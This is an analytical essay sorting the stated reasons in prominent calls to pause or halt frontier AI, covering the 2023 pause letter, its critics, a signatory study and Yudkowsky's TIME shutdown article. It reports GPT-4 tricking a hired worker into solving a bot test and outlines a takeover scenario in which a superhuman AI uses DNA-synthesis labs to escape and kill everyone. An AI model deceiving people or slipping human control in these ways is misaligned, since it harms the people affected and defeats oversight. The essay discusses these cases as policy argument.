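# The reasons given in prominent calls to halt or pause frontier AI

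## What counts as a call to halt AI, and how its reasons can be classified

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, politicians and employees of AI companies have called for a halt to developing the most advanced AI, or for the means to halt it later. They have done so in open letters, magazine articles, a book, a draft treaty and street protests. Some want a halt of a few months, while others want one that could last decades. Their reasons range from job losses to human extinction.

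Those reasons have been in dispute from the start. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause. Critics soon objected that many of its backers were longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the far future. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, they argued that this outlook drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing to living people. It is hard to establish what the backers privately believed, but much easier to check the reasons stated in such calls, given clear terms and a consistent way of sorting them.

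### Frontier AI, training runs and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the training runs that produce them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. The systems that qualify therefore change over time, and GPT-4, the OpenAI model that the 2023 letter used as its upper limit, stopped qualifying long ago.

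In a training run, computers process a very large body of data and adjust the numbers inside a model until its outputs improve. Developers measure a run's computing power, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as the standard threshold for extra scrutiny and estimates that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, each once or twice a year.

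That scarcity explains why most plans for a halt start with computer chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats compute as the main point of intervention because officials could limit access to large stocks of advanced chips, monitor the work done on them or shut them off. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent any training run above a critical threshold. The threshold is an imperfect proxy. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that developers now get more of their gains from reinforcement learning, a separate type of training, and from using more compute each time a finished model runs. A cap on the first stage of training alone would miss both.

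Superintelligence means AI that outperforms all humans at most or essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading companies have made building it a stated goal.

### A pause, a ban and the means to slow down

A pause is a temporary or conditional stop to training more powerful AI systems. The simplest kind lasts for a fixed time, such as the six months called for in the 2023 letter. Another kind begins only when tests reveal a dangerous ability. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes such a scheme for AI developers, and cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Someone can support this kind of pause and still oppose a general moratorium.

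A ban is a stop with no end date, or one that ends only when stated conditions hold. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further. It calls for an international "Halt" on frontier development and deployment, perhaps for decades, until researchers have justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophe.

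The two definitions overlap. In 2023 Barten, who leads the Existential Risk Observatory, and Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, called for an "AI Pause" with no end date. Governments would forbid training any model likely to exceed GPT-4 until regulators were convinced that the model risked neither a takeover nor an uncontrolled intelligence explosion (a loop in which AI keeps improving AI). This is close to a ban. In such cases it seems best to keep the original term and record the conditions beside it.

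A request for the means to slow down is weaker than either. Barnett and Scher use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments shut down dangerous AI projects, and they stress that building it doesn't commit anyone to using it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the text doesn't demand a stop or a pause. Signatories need only believe that a slowdown might one day be necessary, so their reasons can be more modest.

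One much-cited warning belongs to none of these kinds because it did not call for a halt. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, published in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), saying that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger of extinction by AI, as with pandemics and nuclear war.

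### Why extinction is bad on two counts

In this debate, extinction risk is the chance that AI kills every human. It is narrower than existential risk, which also covers other ways of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, estimates a one-in-ten chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years, and that figure includes catastrophes other than extinction.

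Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates two things that could make extinction bad. "Going Extinct" is the event itself, in which everyone alive suffers or dies early. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts world population at 8.2 billion in July 2026, so roughly that many people would die. "Being Extinct" is the state that follows, in which no later generation ever exists. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the event. On a further-loss view, the absence of later generations makes it worse, perhaps enormously.

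The philosopher Derek Parfit used a thought experiment to distinguish the harm of people dying from the harm of human extinction. He compared peace, a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills 100%. If only deaths matter, the difference between the first two outcomes is by far the larger, because about 8.1 billion people die in the 99% catastrophe and only 82 million more die in the other. Parfit nevertheless thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater, because humanity could recover from the first catastrophe but never from the second.

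Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its defenders reason that future people matter as much as present ones, that there could be vastly more of them, and that actions today can affect how their lives go or whether they exist. "Astronomical future value" refers to the worth of those possible lives. Torres traces the first calculation to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who supposed that humanity lasts another ten million years at a constant population, with lives of a hundred years. His total of 500 trillion people implies about five billion alive at any one time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative figure is 10<sup>16</sup> lives, more than a million times the present population. Estimates that include digital people living in computer simulations across the universe reach 10<sup>58</sup>.

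If 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are possible, a policy that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth ten billion lives on average, more than everyone now living. This calculation relies on the contested premise that adding happy people to the world makes it better. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that longtermists who accept this premise often name AI as the leading source of existential risk this century. Bostrom also used large future populations to calculate how much is lost by delaying technology, which complicates any argument for a pause.

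A person can think extinction is worth preventing without accepting any of this. A 1% chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million deaths on average, without any assumption about people not yet born. Torres is a prominent critic of longtermism, doubts that AI will kill everyone, and broadly holds an equivalence view, but still sees very strong reasons to avert an extinction catastrophe because of what it would do to the people who experienced it. So calling for a halt to AI for fear of extinction does not by itself show that someone is a longtermist.

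### The eight kinds of reason

The classification has eight parts. A single document can fall under several of them.

| | Kind of reason | It applies when the author … |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Living people in general | names death or serious harm to people alive now |
| 2 | Children named | mentions children as people at risk |
| 3 | Later generations or long-run potential | names people not yet born, or humanity's long-run future, as the thing lost |
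| 4 | Extinction with no further reason | warns of extinction and does not explain where the loss lies |
| 5 | Loss of control, freedom or dignity | objects that people would no longer govern their own affairs |
| 6 | Present harms | cites damage already under way or close at hand, such as job loss or misinformation |
| 7 | Lack of public consent | objects that the public never agreed to the risk |
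| 8 | Possible moral status of AI | suggests that AI systems may have interests of their own that people could violate |

Kinds 1 and 2 are the living-people reasons, kind 3 is the distant-future reason, and kind 4 is the unspecified extinction reason. Present harms also affect living people, but they have their own row because an author can object to misinformation without believing that AI will kill anyone, and a reader may want to count the two concerns separately.

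The results depend heavily on the line between kinds 1 and 4, so it needs a rule. "Everyone will die" is about people dying, so it goes under kind 1, living people. "Human extinction" and "the end of humanity" could refer to the deaths, the lost future or both, so they go under kind 4 unless the text makes clear which is meant. A stricter reader might object that "everyone will die" is only a vivid way of saying "extinction". Moving such phrases to kind 4 would lower the count of living-people reasons but would not add any distant-future reasons.

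Kind 4 would be unnecessary if everyone who fears extinction did so because of the deaths, and there is some evidence that this is true of ordinary readers. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, gave British participants a version of Parfit's comparison in which the lesser catastrophe kills 80% of people instead of 99%. Of the 213 who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 50 (23%) judged the step from that catastrophe to extinction to be greater than the step from no catastrophe to that one. The share was 50% in a separate group that had first read a short text about the long-term consequences, and 77% among participants told that survivors would go on to a very long and much happier future. Without a prompt, most people weighed the immediate deaths more heavily.

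But the same researchers found that people who work on reducing existential risk consistently gave Parfit's answer, and such people have written or organised several of the calls to halt AI. A bare warning of extinction can therefore mean something different to its author than to most of its readers. Lay people also consider the future when a researcher asks them directly about reasons. Participants in the surveys by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. If a warning doesn't explain why extinction would be bad, it is best counted as giving no explanation.

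Two invented sentences show how the sorting works. The first is "Nobody asked parents whether they would accept a technology that could kill them and their children." The parents are living people (kind 1), the children are mentioned explicitly (kind 2), and "nobody asked" is a complaint about consent (kind 7). Nothing in the sentence concerns later generations. The second is "AI could bring about human extinction, and with it the loss of every generation that might have followed." The loss is specified and lies in the future, so the sentence goes under kind 3 alone. If it ended at the comma, it would go under kind 4.

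### Which documents count, and what a count can miss

Whether a call deserves close reading depends on how many people it reached, who signed it, and whether later campaigners took it up. The *Statement on Superintelligence* easily meets the first criterion, with 71,390 signatures on its website. "Pacing the Frontier" qualifies through its signatories, who work at the companies they want to be able to slow, and it was also taken up quickly. In September 2026, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws borrowed its language in a letter, posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), that called for coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier of AI development". Earlier letters can also influence later ones, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* presents the superintelligence statement as building on its predecessors. These criteria favour famous names and texts in English,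 and they leave out technical designs for a halt, which few people outside the field read.

Counting reasons has limits because a short text leaves out most of its authors' thinking. The demand in the *Statement on Superintelligence* consists of a prohibition and two conditions for lifting it, and mentions no harms. The harms, from economic obsolescence to possible extinction, appear in a paragraph of context above the demand. A complaint about the lack of "broad public consent" appears only in the Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The campaign's list of reasons therefore depends on which of these three pieces one reads, so the count has to record where each reason appears.

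The reasons stated in a call may also not be the ones that motivated its author, and are even less likely to be the ones that motivated its signatories. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 people, mostly early signatories of the 2023 pause letter, and heard back from 37. Most respondents did not share the apocalyptic fears in parts of the letter, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and self-selected, but it is enough to show that a signature is poor evidence of agreement with every reason in a letter. An author might also leave out reasons they do hold. For example, a committed longtermist writing for the general public might mention only the reader's family because that is more persuasive.

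"Our children" is hard to classify because it may mean children alive today, who would die alongside their parents, or future generations in general. The phrase goes under kind 2, and counts as a living-people reason, unless the author also mentions grandchildren's grandchildren or generations to come, in which case kind 3 applies as well. Some of these decisions could reasonably go the other way, so the exact wording matters more than the tally.

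## The 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter of about 600 words, began the public argument over pausing AI. It is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. On 31 March the institute answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which explained that the institute's staff had written the letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign, so the wording reflects what a small group chose to say in public.

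### What the letter asks for

The letter calls on all AI labs to immediately pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If the labs don't agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts should write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that make any system following them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter asks for a halt only to the race towards ever-larger models with unpredictable abilities, not to AI development in general.

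"Pause Giant AI Experiments" asks for a pause of at least six months, but one sentence suggests a longer one. It says that developers should not build powerful AI until there is confidence that it will do good and that its dangers can be controlled. Taken literally, this would have extended the pause until that condition was met, which was never likely to happen within six months. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute admits that the wider reforms would take longer, and hopes that a pause would build the political will for them.

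The limit was vague. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute's answer was to set a threshold on the total computation in a training run, which it used as a rough measure of power.

### The reasons in the text

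The letter opens by warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" without yet naming any. It then cites the Asilomar AI Principles, an earlier set of guidelines for AI research, which state that advanced AI could bring a profound change in the history of life on Earth and should be planned for accordingly. The letter says that this planning is not happening, and that labs are racing to build "digital minds" that even their creators can't understand, predict or reliably control.

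Most of the letter's reasons appear in its second paragraph, as four rhetorical questions and a remark about who should answer them. A later list of reforms adds another reason.

| What the letter raises | Kind of reason |
|---|---|
| Machines that flood information channels with propaganda and untruth | Present harms (6) |
| Automation of all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones" | Present harms (6) |
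| Nonhuman minds that might outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace people | Loss of control (5); possibly unspecified extinction (4) |
| Loss of control of civilization | Loss of control (5) |
| Such decisions left to "unelected tech leaders" | Lack of public consent (7) |
| Economic and political disruption, especially to democracy | Present harms (6) |

The third row is the hardest to label. "Replace us" could mean that machines take over what people do, or that there are no people left. Loss of control seems the better label, because the verbs before it describe people who still exist but no longer matter much. Extinction is also a reasonable reading, but the letter doesn't explain whether extinction would be bad because people would die or because humanity would have no future.

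The body of the letter does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential", and it does not mention deaths, children or later generations. The only reference to children in the whole ten-page document, including notes and signatories, is in the job title of a signatory who writes children's books. The first three rows of the classification (living people in general, children, later generations) are therefore all empty. It is a little surprising that the first is empty, since this is the most famous request to pause AI. The propaganda and unemployment it mentions would hurt people now alive, but it does not mention that AI might kill them.

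The closing paragraph comes closest to giving a distant-future reason. It begins with the promise that humanity "can enjoy a flourishing future with AI", which someone could write without being a longtermist. The promise has no timescale, and the sentences after it concern the letter's readers, saying that "we" can enjoy an "AI summer", reap the rewards of existing systems, and give society time to adapt. The line about the history of life on Earth similarly conveys how large the change could be without mentioning a loss to people not yet born.

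The three present harms only weakly support the demand for a pause. GPT-4 and its rivals could already write propaganda and do parts of people's jobs, and the pause would have left them all in use. Halting the training of larger models might have kept those problems from growing for six months, but the reforms the letter also proposes, such as watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for damage, suit them much better. Loss of control is a stronger reason because it concerns systems more capable than the existing ones, and a pause would target the training of those systems. The argument for the pause therefore relies mainly on the third and fourth questions. It needs no premise about future generations, since losing control of civilization is bad for the people alive at the time.

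The letter also argues that society has held back other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects. A note lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. In the FAQ, the Future of Life Institute adds the 1975 Asilomar conference, which set rules for recombinant DNA after scientists had halted their own experiments. These cases suggest that a pause is possible, but they don't settle whether one is needed. They are also imperfect precedents, since the parties who had to agree in 2023 were companies competing fiercely with one another.

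### The notes and the FAQ

The note to the phrase "profound risks" cites twelve works, and existential risk does appear there. Two of the titles contain the words and a third has "X-risk". The list includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a book by Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute. Most of the twelve deal with controlling systems far more capable than GPT-4. At least three do not: a study of how language models might affect the labour market, a survey of the ethical and social risks of such models, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. *Stochastic Parrots* comes first only because the list is alphabetical, but its place there still caused trouble. Bender pointed out in Popular Science that none of the paper's concerns was about AI becoming too powerful.

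The works cited in the letter's notes include arguments about extinction, and Bostrom, one of the writers cited, is known for counting future lives. But citing a book for the claim that AI is risky doesn't mean endorsing everything its author has written about why survival matters. The notes show which literature the drafters relied on, but they don't change the reasons given in the body of the letter.

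The FAQ addresses present harms more bluntly than the letter. The Future of Life Institute answers "Absolutely not" when asked whether it is unconcerned about them, and lists discrimination and bias, misinformation, concentrated economic power, effects on labour, weapons and environmental damage. It mentions its support for the EU's AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons, and calls the present and future problems "not mutually exclusive". Elsewhere it gives three examples: a drug-design model that researchers repurposed to invent biochemical weapons, GPT-4 tricking a hired worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots, and a person who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. The suicide is the only death in either document, and neither mentions extinction, children or later generations.

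### The charge of longtermism

The four researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" replied on 31 March, the same day as the FAQ, through DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter, including its call for watermarking and its complaint about unelected tech leaders. They mainly objected that it steered attention towards imagined "powerful digital minds". They wrote that such hypothetical risks are the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism", which ignores the harm that AI systems already do. They named three ongoing harms that the letter failed to address: worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in few hands. They wanted transparency rules, companies held accountable for what their products produce, and a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists and those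 who filter disturbing material for AI companies.

Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, made a similar complaint in Popular Science. The letter, Torres said, "says nothing about social justice" and omits harm that companies like OpenAI had already done, such as the very low pay of Kenyan contractors who reviewed graphic content. Torres also thought the signatories were alarmed by the speed of something their own side had started, since longtermists had promoted artificial general intelligence as humanity's saviour and billionaires had funded it.

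The charge mixes claims about a text with claims about an organisation and its donors, and they don't stand or fall together.

DAIR's claim that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms is partly right but too strong. The letter doesn't mention exploited workers, stolen data, bias or discrimination, and the FAQ addressed only some of these omissions. But the letter's first question and one of its proposed reforms concern synthetic media. Its line about tech leaders also raises concentrated power, though only as a question of who decides, without mentioning inequality.

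The inference from "hypothetical risks" to "longtermism" is even weaker. An article in The Conversation calls the phrase "powerful digital minds" a longtermist interpretation of AI, and defines longtermism as the belief that AI poses long-term or existential risks to humanity's future. By that definition, the letter is probably longtermist, and so is nearly everyone who worries about losing control of AI. But the definition leaves out the weight given to future people, which is what makes longtermism distinctive and controversial. Someone who cares only about the next thirty years can still fear losing control of AI in that time, and nothing in the letter's wording requires a longer view.

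A month after the letter, Tegmark (2023), writing under his own name in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, compared superintelligence to an incoming asteroid and warned openly of human extinction. He argued that superintelligence was a nearer prospect than climate change or most people's retirement. He also listed many present harms and wanted more attention paid to all of them. But he wrote too that an aligned superintelligence (one whose goals match human flourishing) could help humanity flourish "for billions of years" and across much of the cosmos. This appeal to the long-run future plays a limited part in the article, as a concession to people who think superintelligence too valuable to stop, while the case for a pause rests on extinction "in coming decades". The appeal is still the sort of argument the critics had in mind, and it came from the letter's chief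 organiser.

Torres developed the argument in June. In an essay about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, separated three meanings of the word:

- Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out for good.
- Final extinction happens when it dies out and leaves no successors.
- Normative extinction happens when it leaves successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

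According to Torres, many notable signatories of that statement hold overlapping views, including longtermism, on which only final and normative extinction ultimately matter. People with these views would see no tragedy if conscious digital beings replaced humanity. In the interview *An odd and peculiar ideology*, Torres also said that longtermists hold a further-loss view, on which eight billion deaths would be bad but the loss of the future would be "much worse".

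Torres was writing about a different document, but his reading can be tested against the letter. Someone who would welcome worthy digital successors should object only to unworthy ones. The letter's third question instead presents replacement by nonhuman minds as a danger whatever those minds are like, which is closer to ordinary attachment to the human species than to the outlook Torres describes. Tegmark, who organised the letter, does make this distinction in his article. He expects a runaway superintelligence to lack human consciousness, compassion and morality, so that people would see it "less as our worthy descendants than as an unstoppable plague". That is very nearly normative extinction. Tegmark's article therefore gives Torres's reading some support, but the letter gives it almost none.

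The claims about the institute are partly documented. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, helped to found it and signed the letter. Fortune (2020) reported that he also co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and was a prominent donor to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Elon Musk, another signatory, has called longtermism a close match for his philosophy. The Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* now lists the programmer Vitalik Buterin as the institute's largest donor by far and states that he has no role in its decisions. Tallinn does have a role, as one of its five directors. The institute takes no money from companies trying to build artificial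 general intelligence, including Musk's.

So the critics were right that people with longtermist sympathies helped to found and fund the institute, but it is less clear how much this explains. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a reply to Torres and Gebru, the writer Ozy Brennan questions whether their label for the whole family of views tells us anything. Torres's own essay gives some reason to share the doubt, because it counts among the believers Google's co-founder Larry Page, who worried that "AI paranoia" would delay the digital future. If people who share an outlook can either want a pause or dread one, then finding that outlook among the letter's backers doesn't explain why they asked for a pause. They also needed a belief about how dangerous the technology is, and the letter discusses that belief.

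### What signatories told two researchers

The people who signed the letter had their own reasons for doing so. Struckman and Kupiec collected some of these reasons within weeks, for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, 143 people in all. Of the 37 who replied, 21 spoke to them in person. The rest could fill in a short form with open questions and statements to rate from 1 to 5. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired professors, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. All of them read and approved how the study represented them. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

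Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected one. Several thought a pause was unrealistic or even the wrong step. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were mistaken, but signed because the leading names gave the letter a chance of public impact. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

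The signatories wanted attention from three audiences. Some hoped to help the developers. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious" when none of them dared to slow down alone. Others were writing to governments. The roboticist Alan Winfield didn't expect a thousand signatures to make a difference, but thought regulators would. The third audience was the public. Moshe Vardi disagreed with nearly all of the text, but valued it as the first public statement from many tech leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Every signatory who answered agreed that development was moving too fast.

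Nearly all of these signatories thought the root problem was that companies were releasing systems nobody understood. Winfield called this plain bad engineering and asked what would happen if railways worked that way. The signatories also read parts of the letter as a warning of apocalypse, though that was mostly not what frightened them. Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us" and that the clear and present danger came first. The letter never mentions extinction, but the phrases "replace us" and "loss of control of our civilization" were evidently enough to suggest an apocalypse to them.

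Respondents also mentioned political manipulation, people growing attached to chatbots, a collapse of trust in what people read, and criminals cloning voices to fake kidnappings. Phillip Isola, who studies computer vision, was most worried about weapons. Most interviewees brought up lost jobs. Several were angry that workers abroad are poorly paid to label data and moderate content, an issue that the "Stochastic Parrots" statement and Torres had accused the letter of ignoring. Some feared companies more powerful than most states. Very few raised the environment. Under the classification, nearly all of these concerns are present harms, with some about loss of control. There was also considerable resentment that a few firms were deciding for everybody. The study lists no concern about the loss of future generations.

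A few signatories did fear extinction. James Koppel, a programming-languages researcher, was the most definite. He did not think it was safe to develop any system more powerful than GPT-4, and argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind. The study doesn't record whether he was concerned about the deaths themselves or the loss of humanity's future, so his argument counts as an unspecified extinction reason.

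Koppel's argument can rest on the 82 million expected deaths calculated earlier, but it must then account for AI's possible benefits. The philosopher Steve Petersen, who also signed, hopes that AI will bring cures for cancer and energy from fusion. If forgoing such systems would lead to more than 82 million deaths over time, counting expected deaths would favour building them. Koppel could reply that narrower, safer systems might produce the same cures. Or he could reject the counting because nobody is entitled to gamble with the life of every person on Earth, however good the odds. Either reply would be enough, and neither requires a view about people not yet born. Someone who gives weight to future lives will find a 1% risk intolerable much more readily.

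### How far the sample can be trusted

The study is good at disproving generalisations. If even a handful of early, prominent signatories signed out of concern about misinformation, jobs or bad engineering, then it's false that signing meant believing in doomsday or in longtermism. This result is also fairly robust to the low response rate. Struckman and Kupiec report their main findings in words such as "almost none" and "a large majority". Even if "a large majority" means only 19 of the 37 respondents, and all 106 people who didn't answer expected an apocalypse, at least 13% of those contacted did not.

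The study is much less reliable for estimating what proportion of signatories held each view. People who disagreed with half the letter may have been especially keen to explain themselves, in which case the sample exaggerates the dissent. It could also understate it. MIT is over-represented, and early signatories, most of whom the Future of Life Institute had approached personally, may differ from the tens of thousands who signed later. The number of later signatories is also uncertain. The institute counted 27,565 signatures in total on 5 May, TIME later reported more than 30,000, and the study's figure is over 50,000. A few early names were false, including that of China's president, Xi Jinping, which someone added before the institute began verifying entries.

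Struckman and Kupiec also designed the interviews to go beyond existential fears and cover the "immediate and non-theoretical" problems that disturbed each signatory most. Their forms asked what made people nervous about AI and whether they expected artificial general intelligence within a lifetime. No question asked why extinction would be bad or whether future generations mattered. A signatory with strong longtermist convictions could have answered every question truthfully without revealing them. The silence about future generations is therefore only mild evidence that signatories gave them little thought, and it is no evidence about the views of the people who wrote the letter.

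### What became of the request

No leading lab paused. In April 2023 Tegmark wrote that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had agreed to, and that "no player can pause alone". When the six months were up, Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, observed that companies and consumers had only adopted the technology faster. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* reported that Tegmark nevertheless counted the letter a success because it had made worry about AI respectable in the mainstream. Most of Struckman and Kupiec's respondents had signed the letter for roughly that purpose.

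In 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and in September 2026 it urged the public to press companies to accept immediate limits on using AI to improve itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known advocate of stopping AI, refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little.

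## The 2023 TIME article calling for a shutdown enforced by treaty

In an article that TIME carried on 29 March 2023, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky proposed an alternative to the six-month pause. He had spent about twenty years, mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, trying to get people to take the danger from AI seriously. He thought a six-month moratorium was better than none, and he respected the people who had signed the letter calling for it. But he wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with governments willing to enforce it by airstrike.

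At a White House briefing the next day, a reporter quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether it was as crazy as it sounded (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). People in the room laughed. Jean-Pierre replied that there was a comprehensive process in place.

### The argument in steps

The article is short and angry, but the argument in it is orderly:

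1. If anyone builds AI smarter than people by anything like present methods, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies.
2. There is no second try, because a failure leaves nobody alive to learn from it.
3. Making such AI safe could take thirty years or more, and AI is advancing much faster than the research on keeping it safe.
4. Nobody can remove the danger by stopping alone, since others would carry on.
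5. So the halt must be worldwide and indefinite.

Nearly all of the argument depends on step 1. Yudkowsky supports it by pointing out that current AI consists of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers", and that nobody knows how to make such a system care about people or other sentient life. He argues that an AI that didn't care about people could kill them without hating them, because it could use their atoms for something else. People would lose any conflict with it, as a ten-year-old would lose at chess to a top program. He also argues that the AI wouldn't stay confined to computers for long, because laboratories already make proteins from DNA sequences that customers email them, and it could use those laboratories to build artificial life.

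This makes the danger plausible, but it does not show that death is the most likely result. The chess comparison concerns only who would win a fight, so a reader could accept it and still doubt that AI would fight people, or that it would be as indifferent to them as Yudkowsky supposes. He also becomes more certain as the article goes on. "The most likely result" could mean a probability of 51%, but by the end he writes that everyone will die if we go ahead. The article gives no percentage. Torres reports his estimate as above 95%, and some readers took it to be above 99%.

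Step 2 relies on the fact that humanity can't recover from extinction, which was Parfit's point. Yudkowsky applies it to engineering. Engineers usually get things right by getting them wrong first, but in this case the first mistake would kill them. That would be just as serious a problem if humanity had only another fifty years to live anyway, so the argument doesn't depend on the long-term future, as a longtermist's might.

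The thirty years in step 3 come from a loose comparison. It took more than sixty years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and Yudkowsky thinks that safety, meaning only that the AI doesn't kill everyone, could easily take half as long. The estimate is rough, but his argument requires only that the safety work take longer than building the dangerous AI.

For step 4, Yudkowsky relies mostly on what he has heard from researchers. He writes that many of them expect a catastrophe but carry on because others would continue if they quit. The same problem applies to countries, since others could continue if one stopped. Yudkowsky (2026) later argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that if data centres were legal only in Iceland, developers could still build an AI there that killed everyone everywhere else.

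Yudkowsky calls for a ban and states no condition for lifting it. His argument implies one, though, because there would be no reason for the ban if somebody worked out how to build such AI safely.

### The reasons he gives

| What Yudkowsky writes about | Kind of reason |
|---|---|
| Everyone on Earth dying | Living people (1) |
| His partner's daughter Nina, who may not grow up | Children (2) |
| Policymakers' own kids | Children (2) |
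| Children "who did not choose this" | Children (2); arguably lack of consent (7) |
| "Extinction", in two places | Living people (1), since he makes clear that he means deaths |
| The death of all biological life on Earth | None of the eight |
| AI that may be conscious and deserve rights | Possible moral status of AI (8) |

These reasons are nearly the reverse of those in the six-month letter, which raised present harms and loss of control but not deaths or children. Yudkowsky mentions no present harms. He thinks people would be unable to control a superhuman AI, but this concerns him only because the AI would then kill them. He doesn't discuss a future in which people survive under the rule of machines.

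Nina is the daughter of Yudkowsky's partner, who emailed him on 16 March, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Nina had lost a tooth on the day that her mother saw GPT-4 "blow away those standardized tests", and the coincidence overwhelmed her mother. Yudkowsky describes this as the grief of seeing your daughter lose her first tooth and thinking that she won't get the chance to grow up. He quotes the email to explain why he has no patience left for political manoeuvring over a six-month moratorium. He doesn't present it as evidence that AI is dangerous, and it isn't, but it is unusually good evidence about motives. His partner wrote to him in private and gave permission to quote her only later, so she wasn't choosing her words to persuade TIME's readers.

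The line about policymakers is more tactical. Yudkowsky writes that a request this large can succeed only if they realise that, under business as usual, "their own kids are going to die too". He is openly describing what it would take to persuade people in power, which gives some support to the suspicion that authors mention families because it persuades people. The email suggests that he also meant it, though. In his closing lines, he writes that those who will die include children who "did not do anything wrong". He also says that they "did not choose this", which is the closest he comes to an objection about consent.

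The classification has no category for animals and plants, so it does not cover the death of all biological life. This matters little for the present question, because Yudkowsky is describing the deaths of creatures alive now, not a loss to later generations of any species.

In an aside, Yudkowsky considers whether AI might become conscious, though he says that none of the danger depends on this. He thinks GPT-4 was probably only imitating talk of self-awareness, but that after another step as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, nobody could honestly answer "probably not" when asked whether an AI was self-aware. People might then create minds that ought to have rights and that nobody should own. He also sees this uncertainty as a danger to people, because developers who can't tell whether they have made a conscious being don't know what they are doing, "and that is dangerous and you should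 stop".

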